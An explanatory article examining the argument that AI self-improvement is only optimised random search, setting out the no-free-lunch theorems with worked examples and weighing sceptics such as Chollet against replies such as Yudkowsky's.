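# Self-improving AI, random search and the no-free-lunch theorems

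## What is the claim that self-improvement is only optimised random search?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, and each improvement helps to make the next. Since the 1950s, some researchers have predicted that this process, once under way, would speed up until machines far surpassed human ability. Others expect it to be slow or to stall. One group of sceptics argues that self-improvement is only random search with refinements, because whoever improves an AI system, person or machine, tries things and keeps what works. They accept that intelligence makes the trials less wasteful, but argue that the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s, rule out any way of choosing trials that is better in general.

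### Search, and a loop that improves the searcher

Suppose researchers want to improve a working training algorithm, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers, example after example, until the model does its task well. They change something in it, such as the size of the first adjustments or the order of two operations, train a small model with the altered version, and count how many test pictures the model labels correctly. If the count rises, they keep the change, and either way the result helps them choose what to try next. This is search, which means proposing candidates, testing them against an objective and using the results to choose what to test next. Here the candidates are possible training algorithms, and the objective function is the rule that scores each one, in this case by counting correct labels.

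Random search, the crudest kind of search, draws candidates blindly and ignores earlier results. If one blind change in 1,000 improves the training algorithm, random search has a hit rate of one in 1,000 and needs 1,000 trials on average for each improvement. A good research team might have a hit rate of one in 20, and so need 20 trials on average. The team is doing human-designed search, in which people worked out the rules for choosing candidates. Those rules may be written into a computer program or be habits of a research group.

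An AI model could propose the changes instead. If one of its proposals yields a better training algorithm, the laboratory can use it to train a better model, and that model can propose the next round of changes. This is recursive self-improvement. People disagree mostly about the takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability at AI research to far beyond it. A very fast takeoff is informally called "foom", and the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea in 2008 in blog posts later published as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*).

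The classic argument for a fast takeoff comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Good had made much the same argument in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and Alan Turing had said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us. The philosopher Thorstad splits the modern form of the idea into two parts: artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, and their intelligence then grows at a rapidly accelerating rate. The sceptics mostly dispute the second part. They can accept that the model in the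 laboratory will find a better training algorithm and still doubt that its successor will find the next one any faster.

### Why sceptics expect the loop to stall

The oldest reason for doubt is that decades of learning programs made some progress and then stalled. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes a dictum with a fairly strong following among AI researchers and cognitive scientists, that the idea of a machine improving itself without limit is a mistake, the "bootstrap fallacy". The most commonly cited examples are AM and Eurisko, both by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts using rules of thumb that Lenat had written. Eurisko could also revise its rules of thumb, which made it an early attempt at the loop described above. Both seemed to work well and then stopped making progress. Hall adds that genetic programming, which breeds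 programs by random variation and selection, reached the same limit on complexity. Other programs of the period that learned from experience could not learn outside an area fixed in advance, and the more ambitious "general" architectures "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

Hall also gives the sceptics' theoretical explanation for this record. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some conclusions to others that fit the same data. A strong bias speeds up learning but narrows what the learner can learn. It also makes the learner more likely to settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but far from the best. In the training-algorithm example, a model with a strong bias towards small adjustments of step size will quickly find good changes of that kind, but may never try a very different change that would have helped more. A model with no bias can only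 search at random. The sceptics conclude that any learner fast enough to be useful has limited generality, so no machine can improve itself without bound.

Hall reports all this but rejects it. He points out that evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. His other counterexample is the scientific community. A single researcher may be stuck with the wrong bias, but the community can search among biases until one fits. He still expects a slower takeoff than Good's paragraph suggests, because he thinks AI systems would first have to reach the level of research scientists, and there would have to be a community of them.

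A second doubt is that discovery depends on luck, for people as much as for machines. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a November 2011 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many members took an intelligence explosion seriously, makes this case. The post grants that intelligence, unlike evolution, has goals, plans ahead, experiments directly, copies solutions from others and can leap to a good design even when every design in between would be worse. But it argues that these advantages help with things the searcher already knows to look for. Truly new ideas are "unknown unknowns", and the post claims that intelligence and evolution alike depend on "dumb luck" to find them. It describes Einstein as lucky to have been born when earlier discoveries had made his own possible. It also suggests that the noisiness of the human brain might help, since distraction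 can lead people to ideas that the evidence doesn't point to.

The post's central image is a searchlight. More intelligence makes the light brighter, but the next discovery may be further away, and an explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than that distance. Suppose the second model in the laboratory is twice as good as the first at picking promising changes, but the easy improvements are gone and the remaining ones are four times as rare. Its hit rate is then half the first model's, so it needs twice as many trials to find the next improvement. If the remaining improvements were only one and a half times as rare, it would need a quarter fewer trials than the first model. The image doesn't establish which case is real, and the post's author says nobody knows whether intelligence "quickly hits diminishing returns".

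The post's main example is flight, where engineers had not matched the energy efficiency or agility of birds and insects. Readers objected that the physics of materials makes small things stronger relative to their size than big ones, regardless of who designed them. Another reader suggested a reason for diminishing returns that does not depend on luck. Designing circuits and managing memory involve versions of the travelling-salesman problem and graph colouring, for which nobody has found a fast method that works in every case. If no such method exists, better hardware and software might soon become very hard to find. The same reader listed ways around this problem, the most ordinary being that the cases that come up in practice may be much easier than the worst ones.

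François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, invoked the no-free-lunch theorems in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a response by Yudkowsky, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay passage by passage. In the quoted passages, Chollet argues that "general" intelligence does not exist, because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems. He concludes that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a particular problem, such as being an octopus or being human.

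Chollet's other arguments do not depend on the theorem. People with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over their circumstances, so he infers that a better brain alone would not achieve much either. Civilisation, with its books, computers and institutions, is already a self-improving system, and he judges its progress to be roughly linear, with physics advancing about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He also argues that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks. For example, a model that generates changes 1,000 times faster than a person is still limited by the time it takes to train each test model.

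In the LessWrong discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, one participant put the mathematical part of Chollet's argument more bluntly than the quoted passages do. The participant disagreed with Chollet's conclusions but wanted to present his argument at its strongest. They wrote that no intelligent algorithm outperforms random search on all problems, or even on most of them, and that if a general intelligence is an algorithm that can optimise on every problem, then the only general intelligences are random search and its derivatives. Another participant thought the theorem was irrelevant and found only the passage on bottlenecks convincing, which repeated an objection Hanson had made years before.

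The most recent of these replies was to an actual experiment, similar to the running example. In April 2020 Edd Gent reported in *Science* on a program that evolves machine-learning algorithms. It starts by combining mathematical operations at random to make 100 candidates, which it tests on a simple task such as telling a picture of a cat from one of a truck. It then creates thousands more and discards the poor ones. The program rediscovered several classic techniques, including neural networks, and the researchers hoped to scale it up.

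Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) includes a response from Jonathan Bartlett, a computer programmer and philosopher. Mind Matters is an outlet of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, and its appeal for support refers to "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Bartlett said that the work of David Wolpert and William Macready, who published no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, had still not sunk in. He said that no search is good on every search space, and compared hoping for one to hoping for a perpetual-motion machine, except that the case against universal search is pure mathematics. He was not surprised that the program solved some problems, but he thought it was a deep misunderstanding to expect the same on larger and broader ones.

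In the same article, another contributor, Eric Holloway, gives the example of a word ladder, in which the player changes one letter at a time and each step must be a word. CAT can become DOG through COT and COG, but no such route leads from TRANSMUTATION to PERAMBULATION. Holloway argues that a search that solves small problems in small steps may find no path on large ones. He goes further than Bartlett, claiming that optimising for an objective function can never yield a fundamental insight and that humans are the only known source of such insights.

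### The argument as a chain of premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Put together, their claims make a chain of five steps:

1. New ideas come from trial and error.
2. Intelligence only refines the trials.
3. No refinement helps on all problems.
4. So a system that improves itself gains no general advantage over human-designed search.
5. So takeoff is slow, or does not happen.

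Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. The first requires that inventors cannot tell beforehand which idea will work, not that they choose ideas at random, and the history of science offers evidence on whether they can. The second depends heavily on the word "only". In the laboratory example, the researchers' refinements cut the number of trials from 1,000 to 20, a factor of 50. Calling the result "optimised random search" leaves open how much larger that factor could get, but experiments can measure it.

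Premise 3 is the mathematical one. A no-free-lunch theorem is a proof that all search or learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. No experiment could refute the theorem, given its assumptions.

Step 4 does not follow from premise 3 alone. It needs the empirical assumption that a method with no advantage when averaged over all possible problems also has none on the problems that arise in AI research. Yudkowsky denies this assumption in the MIRI reply. Step 5 needs empirical support too. Even if machines searched no better than people, they might search faster or in far greater numbers, so a sceptic who argues for a slow takeoff has to add something like Chollet's bottlenecks.

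The sceptics also disagree about whether the claim applies to human researchers. If premise 3 covers every searcher, it covers them too, and machines and human researchers are on an equal footing. The LessWrong post on luck and Chollet's essay both treat them this way. Holloway exempts human insight, so on his account a self-improving machine would fall behind any team that included people. His argument needs the extra premise that human insight is something other than search, which does not follow from the theorems.

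The conclusion has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version is that no system can become better at search in general, however much computing power it has and however many rounds of improvement it goes through. This depends entirely on premise 3 and the step from 3 to 4, so if those hold, no measurements are needed to establish it. Bartlett holds this version, and so does Chollet where he relies on the theorem.

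In the weak version of the claim, the advantage exists but is small or soon runs out. Whether this is true depends on how much a better model raises the hit rate, how quickly the remaining improvements become rarer, and how long each test takes. The searchlight argument and Chollet's material on bottlenecks belong to this version. Someone can accept the weak version and reject the strong one. Hall comes close to this, since he believes that unlimited self-improvement is possible but expects it to arrive slowly.

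In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued for the weak version of the claim using a historical case. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. He led a team on that plan for years, and in 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand people. Hanson considered this as good a setting for runaway improvement as one could ask for. Yet the team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. He thinks this was because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky attributed much of the difference between Engelbart's team and a self-improving AI to what he called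 recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work.

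## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

The mathematical premise in the sceptics' argument comes from *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), in which Wolpert and Macready proved that all search methods, including random search, perform equally well on average over all possible objective functions. Wolpert had published a similar theorem about learning in 1996, and both proofs are essentially counting arguments.

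### The search theorem

The theorem assumes a finite set $X$ of candidates and a finite set $Y$ of possible scores. In the laboratory example, the objective function $f$ is a table that lists the score of every possible change to the training algorithm. Nobody has this table, and the only way to learn an entry is to run the test. There are $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible tables, so even ten candidates and a hundred possible scores give $10^{20}$ tables.

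A search method, $a$, is a rule for choosing the next test. It takes the candidates tested so far, together with their scores, and picks an untested one. After $m$ tests it has produced an ordered list of $m$ scores, which Wolpert and Macready write as $d_m^y$. Their first theorem is that for any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$, any $m$ and any list of scores,

$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

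Here $P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a)$ is the probability of getting the list $d_m^y$ by running method $a$ for $m$ tests on the function $f$, and $\sum_f$ means adding up over every possible $f$. If the method involves no randomness, each function leads to one list, so the probability is 1 if that list is $d_m^y$ and 0 otherwise. The sum is then the number of functions on which the method gets $d_m^y$, and by the theorem this number is the same for every method.

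The usual measures of success, such as the best score so far or the number of tests before the first improvement, depend only on the list of scores. Since all methods get each list equally often, they have the same average success by any such measure. Across all possible functions, hill climbing, which keeps moving to better neighbouring candidates, finds high scores no more often than a method that deliberately moves to worse ones. Wolpert and Macready point out that this is far from what most people would expect. They also proved a second theorem, for objective functions that change during the search, by averaging over every possible way the function could change.

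### A case small enough to check

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1, where 1 means an improvement. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible objective functions. Two search methods get two tests each. The fixed method always tests A and then B. The adaptive method tests A first, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0.

| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed order gets | Adaptive rule gets |
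|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 (no 1 found) | 0, 0 (no 1 found) |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 (no 1 found) | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 (no 1 found) |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both methods find a 1 on six of the eight functions. Neither finds one on 000, which has none. The fixed order also misses the 1 in 001, and the adaptive rule misses the 1 in 010. Each of the four possible lists of scores appears twice in each column, as the theorem requires.

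No cleverer rule would do better. The first candidate a method tests, whichever it is, scores 1 on four of the eight functions. On the other four, the two remaining candidates take every combination of scores, so the one tested second scores 1 on two of them. Every method therefore finds a candidate that scores 1 within two tests on six of the eight functions. Random search also averages six, provided it skips candidates it has already tested.

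### Why earlier scores are no guide

The general proof repeats this step $m$ times, starting with all possible functions. Whichever candidate the method tests first, each possible score occurs on an equal share of the functions. The functions that match the score the method got still include every combination of scores for the other candidates. Whichever of those the method tests next, the remaining functions again split equally among the possible scores. After $m$ tests, exactly $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions are left, whatever the scores were and whichever candidates the method chose. In the small example that is $2^{3-2} = 2$, which is why each list appears twice.

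Wolpert and Macready prove this by induction. They explain that the proof works because summing over all functions removes any connection between a method's past and future performance. The proof also covers methods that make random choices.

Toussaint (2024) derives the result more quickly from probabilities in the lecture slides *No Free Lunch*. Suppose the scores of different candidates are independent, like rolls of identical dice. Then the next score has the same odds whatever the earlier scores were and whichever candidate the method tries next. Picking a function at random, with every possible function equally likely, is equivalent to rolling a separate die for each candidate, so no method can do better than another. Toussaint calls the theorem "almost trivial" and thinks the difficult part is deciding what to conclude from it.

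Suppose $n$ of the $|X|$ candidates are good enough. According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, any method that never repeats a test needs $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$ tests on average to find one of them. The average is over all functions with $n$ such candidates. If there are a million possible changes to the training algorithm and 1,000 of them are improvements, the average is 1,000,001 / 1,001, or about 999 tests.

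The good research team in the earlier example needed only 20. A team might get lucky on one function, but no method could give it that advantage on average over every way of placing the improvements. The team could not learn from its failures where to look next, and its experience of what usually works would be useless. So if a sceptic accepts that skilled researchers reliably beat random search at improving training algorithms, they must also accept that the improvements are not scattered in the way the average assumes.

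### The learning theorem and Hume's problem

Wolpert's earlier theorem is about prediction rather than search. A learner gets a training set of inputs with their correct outputs and has to guess the outputs for other inputs. Let A, B and C now be three pictures, and let 1 mean "cat" and 0 mean "truck". The eight functions are the eight ways to label the pictures. A learner that knows the labels of A and B has to guess the label of C. Whatever the two known labels are, two of the eight functions fit them, and they give C different labels. Either guess is right for one function and wrong for the other, so every learner is right half the time, averaged over all eight functions.

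*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general count. With $n$ inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ inputs in the training set, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data. At any input outside the training set, $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions give each possible output. For example, if there are two possible labels and a learner knows the labels of seven pictures out of ten, eight functions fit, and four of them label the next picture "cat".

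The paper also considers a learner that draws hypotheses at random until one does well on a set of held-back examples. On inputs outside the training and held-back examples, that hypothesis is still a blind guess.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, measured error only on inputs outside the training set, so a learner could not get credit just for memorising its examples. He called this off-training-set error. If each wrong answer counts as one error and each right answer as none, then for any two learning methods there are, loosely speaking, "as many" target functions on which the first has the lower expected error as there are on which the second does. *No Free Lunch Theorems*, a website that collects this literature, states the result in symbols. The expected error $E(C \mid f, m)$, averaged over all $f$, is the same for every learner, where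 $C$ is the off-training-set error, $f$ the target function and $m$ the size of the training set. So is the average of $E(C \mid f, d)$, the expected error for a particular training set $d$.

Whether the theorem holds depends on how errors are counted. Suppose the outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the penalty is the square of the distance from the right answer. A learner that always guesses 5 then has an average penalty of 10 across all functions, while one that always guesses 10 has an average penalty of 35. This is a real exception to the theorem, but the better learner has learned nothing from the data. It scores better because guessing the middle avoids the largest errors.

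Wolpert (2012), in *What the No Free Lunch Theorems Really Mean*, describes the learning theorems as a formal version of doubts that go back at least to David Hume. Hume argued in 1739–40 that seeing two things occur together, however often, gives us no reason to infer anything about cases we have not experienced. Such an inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and we cannot establish that assumption from experience without already relying on it. The theorem adds a count of the possible functions to this argument. In the picture example, for every function that continues a pattern in the known labels, another fits those labels equally well and breaks the pattern.

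Wolpert gives the example of two scientists who form theories from the same experiments. If the first is better at predicting new experiments in one set of universes, the second is better in the remaining ones. Both sets may contain universes that would have produced exactly the same data, in which case the scientists cannot tell from the data which set they are in. Choosing between learning methods by their past record does not help either, because that is itself a way of learning from data.

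Hume's problem applies to people as much as to machines, but scientists have still made successful predictions. The theorem implies that their success depends on living in a world that suits their methods, and that they cannot prove from data alone that they live in such a world. It does not imply that their predictions will start to fail.

### The condition for a tie

The result also holds for some smaller sets of functions, which matters because nobody needs a method that works on all possible functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley worked out exactly which sets in 2001. Igel and Toussaint restate the 2001 theorem in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*: all methods that never repeat a test have the same average performance over an equally weighted set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if, for every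 function it contains, it also contains every function that results from shuffling that function's scores among the candidates.

The three functions with a single 1 (100, 010 and 001) form such a set, because shuffling the scores of any of them gives one of the three. The fixed order finds the 1 on 100 and 010, and the adaptive rule finds it on 100 and 001, so they tie at two out of three. Without 001, the set is no longer closed, since moving the 1 to C gives a function outside it. The fixed order then finds the 1 every time, but the adaptive rule finds it only half the time, because it uses a test on C, where neither remaining function has a 1. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) calls the set of three the "permutation closure" of the set of two, meaning the smallest closed set that contains it.

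Igel and Toussaint describe closed sets by grouping functions according to how many candidates get each score, regardless of which candidates get it. The eight functions fall into four groups: one function with no 1s, three with one 1, three with two 1s, and one with three 1s. The closed sets are those made up of whole groups, so only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of these functions are closed. This share falls very fast as the number of candidates grows.

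In their later paper, Igel and Toussaint extended the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. All methods tie if and only if any two functions in the same group are equally likely, but the groups can have any probabilities. In the example, 111 could be a hundred times as likely as 000 without favouring any method, as long as a single 1 is equally likely to be at A, B or C.

Under this condition, earlier scores can carry some information. If exactly one of A, B and C scores 1, and A has scored 0, the chance that B scores 1 rises from a third to a half. The chance for C rises just as much, so there is still no reason to test one before the other. Toussaint assumed independent scores in his short proof, but a tie requires only that the evidence never favours one untested candidate over another.

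It might seem that any departure from equal probabilities would rescue a favourite method. To show why it would not, Wolpert and Macready write the chance of getting a given list of scores as

$$P(d_m^y \mid m, a) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a)\,P(f)$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that $f$ is the problem at hand. One factor describes the method and the other describes the problems, so performance depends on how well the two match. If the only likely functions are 100 and 010, the fixed order is the better match. If they are 100 and 001, the adaptive rule is. Someone who knows only that the probabilities are unequal has no grounds for choosing either method. Indeed, Wolpert proved that averaging over all possible distributions $P(f)$ brings the tie back.

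Wolpert and Macready illustrate a good match with the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Researchers have worked on it for years, and their methods suit the versions that interest them.

### What the theorems assume about search

The sets of candidates and scores must both be finite. Any search on a digital computer meets this condition, because the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) gives continuous optimisation, where candidates can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, as a clear case in which the theorems do not apply and some methods provably do better on average. Toussaint, however, thinks that whether the theorems apply there depends on which probability distributions over continuous functions one accepts as mathematically sound. He also thinks the main point holds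 either way, which is that no method can search intelligently if one candidate's score carries no information about the scores of others some distance away.

The theorems also assume that repeated tests do not count. Without this assumption, some methods would be worse than others. A method that tests A twice, for example, finds a 1 on only four of the eight functions. Many practical methods, including evolutionary algorithms, do retest candidates, and Wolpert and Macready handle this by counting only distinct tests. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) analyzes the methods as people run them and finds that revisiting breaks the permutation condition, so these methods need not tie.

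The theorem measures effort only by the number of tests. Wolpert and Macready state that measures based on anything else, such as clock time, are outside the scope of their results. A method that takes a week to choose each test counts as equal to one that takes a millisecond, as long as both need the same number of tests. So the theorem doesn't apply to the advantage a machine gains by running tests faster than people do.

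The search is also "black-box", meaning that scores are the only information about $f$ that the method receives while it runs. Wolpert and Macready therefore exclude branch and bound, a technique that rejects whole families of candidates by looking at partial solutions. For example, a route planner that uses branch and bound can drop every route that begins with a detour if the detour alone is longer than the best complete route found so far. Similarly, a researcher who reads the training code and realises that a change would crash it has learned something about $f$ without running a test.

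### What does not follow

In their 1997 paper, Wolpert and Macready warned that good results on a few sample problems may not carry over to others. Stronger claims about the theorems are common, even among people who know them well. In *No Free Lunch*, an introduction to that paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian write that anyone who claims an algorithm is better because of test results is "actually proving it's worse". This is correct for the average over all functions outside the tests, weighted equally. But a user has no reason to care about that average unless those functions are equally likely to come up, and Wolpert writes that nobody should read the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution.

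*Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post, criticizes a different habit. People in machine learning often cite Wolpert's 1996 paper for the claim that no one model can be the best at everything. The post argues that the paper shows, roughly, that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions. Toussaint applies the same reading to general intelligence. It cannot exist if "general" means making no assumptions, so he asks its proponents which assumptions they are making. This conclusion is much weaker than Chollet's, because an assumption such as "similar candidates usually get similar scores" could hold for a very wide range of problems, and a method built on it would have an advantage on all of them.

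The theorems also allow one method to beat another on a given problem. On 001, the adaptive rule finds the 1 and the fixed order misses it. Wins and losses need not be symmetric. Wolpert and Macready constructed a case with three candidates, three possible scores and a specially designed measure of success, in which one method beats another by two points on one function but never loses to it by two points. The two methods' averages are still equal because the other method makes up the difference with smaller wins. Wolpert has since speculated that such asymmetries might eventually justify some of the rules of thumb that almost everyone uses.

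On average over all functions, random search ties with hill climbing and with the method that deliberately moves to worse candidates, so it isn't the best method either. It ties only if it keeps a record of the candidates it has tested, because otherwise it will sometimes test the same one twice. With two tests on each of the eight functions, random search without a record finds a 1 on five and a third of them on average, compared with six for every method that avoids repeats.

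## Do the theorems apply to the problems the real world sets?

All search methods perform equally well on average only when every way of shuffling the scores among the candidates is equally likely. Real problems are far more regular. For example, similar candidates tend to get similar scores, and a short computer program can usually calculate the score of any candidate. Regularities like these allow some methods to outperform others. The sceptics' best answer is that a regularity helps only methods that suit it, and that nobody can prove that future problems will resemble past ones.

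### Three candidates in order

Suppose A, B and C are versions of the training algorithm that show the model 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 example pictures. A version scores 1 if the resulting model labels enough test pictures correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. If extra examples never make the model worse, the score cannot fall from A to B or from B to C. Then only four of the eight possible objective functions remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111.

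If these four functions are equally likely, a searcher who tests C first finds a 1 in three of the four cases, compared with two for B and one for A. A single test can also settle the other scores. If C scores 0, so do A and B, and if A scores 1, so do B and C. If all eight functions were equally likely, C's score would give no information about the other two.

The saving grows with the number of candidates. A thousand candidates in order have 1,001 possible patterns of this kind. Ten tests are enough to identify the right one, because each test in the middle of the remaining range halves the possibilities. Without the ordering, finding all the scores would take all 1,000 tests.

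The set of four ordered functions is not closed under permutation, since it contains 001 but not 010. Most sets of functions are not closed either. Igel and Toussaint's counting method gives 15 closed sets out of 255 for three candidates, 31 out of 65,535 for four and 63 out of about 4.3 billion for five.

The count alone doesn't settle whether the problems of AI research form a closed set, because nobody chose the set at random. A more useful question is what those problems would have to be like for all methods to tie. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, answers this for genetic algorithms, which breed candidates written as strings of "genes". If all methods tie, two candidates that share 98% of their genes are no more likely to have similar scores than two that share 2%. Changing one gene then alters the score as much, on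 average, as replacing the whole string.

Streeter also imagines sampling 1,000 candidates from each of two families, then betting on which family's next candidate will score higher. The first sample averages 0.7 and the second 0.3. Under the theorem's assumptions, this difference is an extreme coincidence and gives no reason to prefer either family. Anyone who would bet on the first family has rejected those assumptions for that problem. A research team makes the same bet whenever it keeps working on a kind of change that has worked before.

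### Problems that a short program can describe

Description length, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, is a more general measure of regularity. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter note that the phrase "one million ones" fully describes a string of a million 1s, while a record of a million coin tosses would probably need a description of about a million bits.

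Almost all strings are like the coin tosses, as Goldblum and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. There are too few short programs to generate most of them. Fewer than one string in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

The same holds for objective functions, because an objective function is a list of scores. Streeter considers a problem with 500-byte candidates and 4-byte scores. The full list of scores would take about 2⁴⁰⁰⁵ bits, far more than any computer could hold. In practice, a program of perhaps tens of megabytes calculates each score when it is needed. Every objective function run on a computer is therefore in the tiny minority with short descriptions.

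The tie between search algorithms breaks if the set contains every function up to some limit on description length, with equal weight. Suppose there are 65,536 numbered candidates, and one objective function gives 1 to the odd numbers and 0 to the even ones. A very short program computes this function. Shuffling its scores produces more than 2⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ different functions, but if the limit is 10,000 bits, fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ programs fit within it, so most of the shuffled functions exceed the limit. The set therefore contains the original function but not all its shuffled versions, so it isn't closed under permutation.

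The limit can be extremely large. For 32-byte candidates and one-byte scores, Streeter's proof rules out a tie for any limit from a few tens of bytes up to about 9 × 10⁷⁷ bits, which is about 1% of the estimated number of atoms in the universe (10⁸⁰).

Instead of a sharp limit, one can give shorter descriptions more weight. The standard way to do this is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. It gives an objective function $f$ the probability

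$$P_U(f) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}$$

where the sum runs over every program $p$ that computes $f$, and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. This is the chance of producing a program for $f$ by tossing a coin for each bit. A 100-bit program contributes $2^{-100}$, and each extra bit halves the contribution. No complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total probability from exceeding 1. The prior is a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

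Streeter proves that search methods don't all tie under this prior either. They would tie only if every shuffled version of a function were as likely as the original. But a function with a $k$-bit program has a probability of at least $2^{-k}$, and at most $2^k$ functions can have a probability that high. If the function has more than $2^k$ shuffled versions, some of them must be less likely than the original.

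As Streeter acknowledges, these proofs show only that some methods beat others by some measure of success. They do not show that any method beats random search, or that the measure is one anybody would use. There is also reason to expect only a small advantage under the universal prior. Some functions give one candidate out of a million a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. A program for any of these functions needs only about 20 bits to identify the top candidate, plus a few fixed instructions, so the prior gives them considerable weight. Yet a searcher can do little except go through the candidates one by one. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley had already used such "needle-in-the-haystack" functions to show that a set can be closed even though each of its members has a short description.

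A large advantage over random search needs a more specific regularity, such as the ordering in the example of the 1,000 candidates.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on general intelligence

Chollet used the theorem to argue that intelligence is always specialised, since no algorithm outperforms chance on all possible problems. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but argues that it doesn't matter here, because we live in a "low-entropy" universe, one much more orderly than a random arrangement of its parts. His main example is Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting the next toss of a coin that may be biased.

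The rule starts from the assumption that the coin's long-run share of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the probability that the next toss is heads is

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, the probability is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about 2/3. A research team could use the rule to predict whether a certain kind of change will help. If eight out of ten such changes have worked, the rule gives the next one a 9/12, or 75%, chance of working.

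Someone who thinks all sequences of tosses are equally likely learns nothing from the same evidence. After 1,000 heads in a row, they still give heads a probability of one half, because they think 1,000 heads followed by a tail is as likely as 1,001 heads.

Two tosses are enough to show the difference. If all sequences are equally likely, heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each have a probability of 1/4. Laplace's rule gives 1/3 each to heads-heads and tails-tails, and 1/6 to each of the two mixed sequences. The extra probability for heads-heads and tails-tails is taken from the mixed sequences, and in this sense there is no free lunch. But the rule helps whenever coins are biased, in either direction.

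Yudkowsky compares predictors from the narrowest to the most general. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal if that is the coin's true probability and useless otherwise. Laplace's rule gets to roughly 3/4 within a dozen tosses and close to 0.73 after a couple of hundred, and it could also have learned 0.07. A person is more general still. If the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles at a probability of 1/3 for heads on every toss, while a person notices the pattern and predicts each toss almost with certainty. The most general method is Solomonoff induction, which predicts from the universal prior. It could learn any pattern that a sufficiently short program generates, but no real computer could carry it out.

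Of these, only the fixed rule does much worse than guessing when the coin is fair. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, for example, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 0.549. So a predictor can become more general and still do only slightly worse when there is nothing to learn.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, objects to the assumption behind rules like Laplace's, though his target is the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, not Yudkowsky. Statistical physics treats every pattern of a magnet's up-or-down spins as equally likely. In a large magnet, the share pointing up is then almost certain to be close to half, whereas Laplace's assumption would make every share equally likely. This is a good objection to treating the assumption as true everywhere. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's point, because someone using Laplace's rule on those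 spins would see about half of them pointing up and soon predict roughly 50–50.

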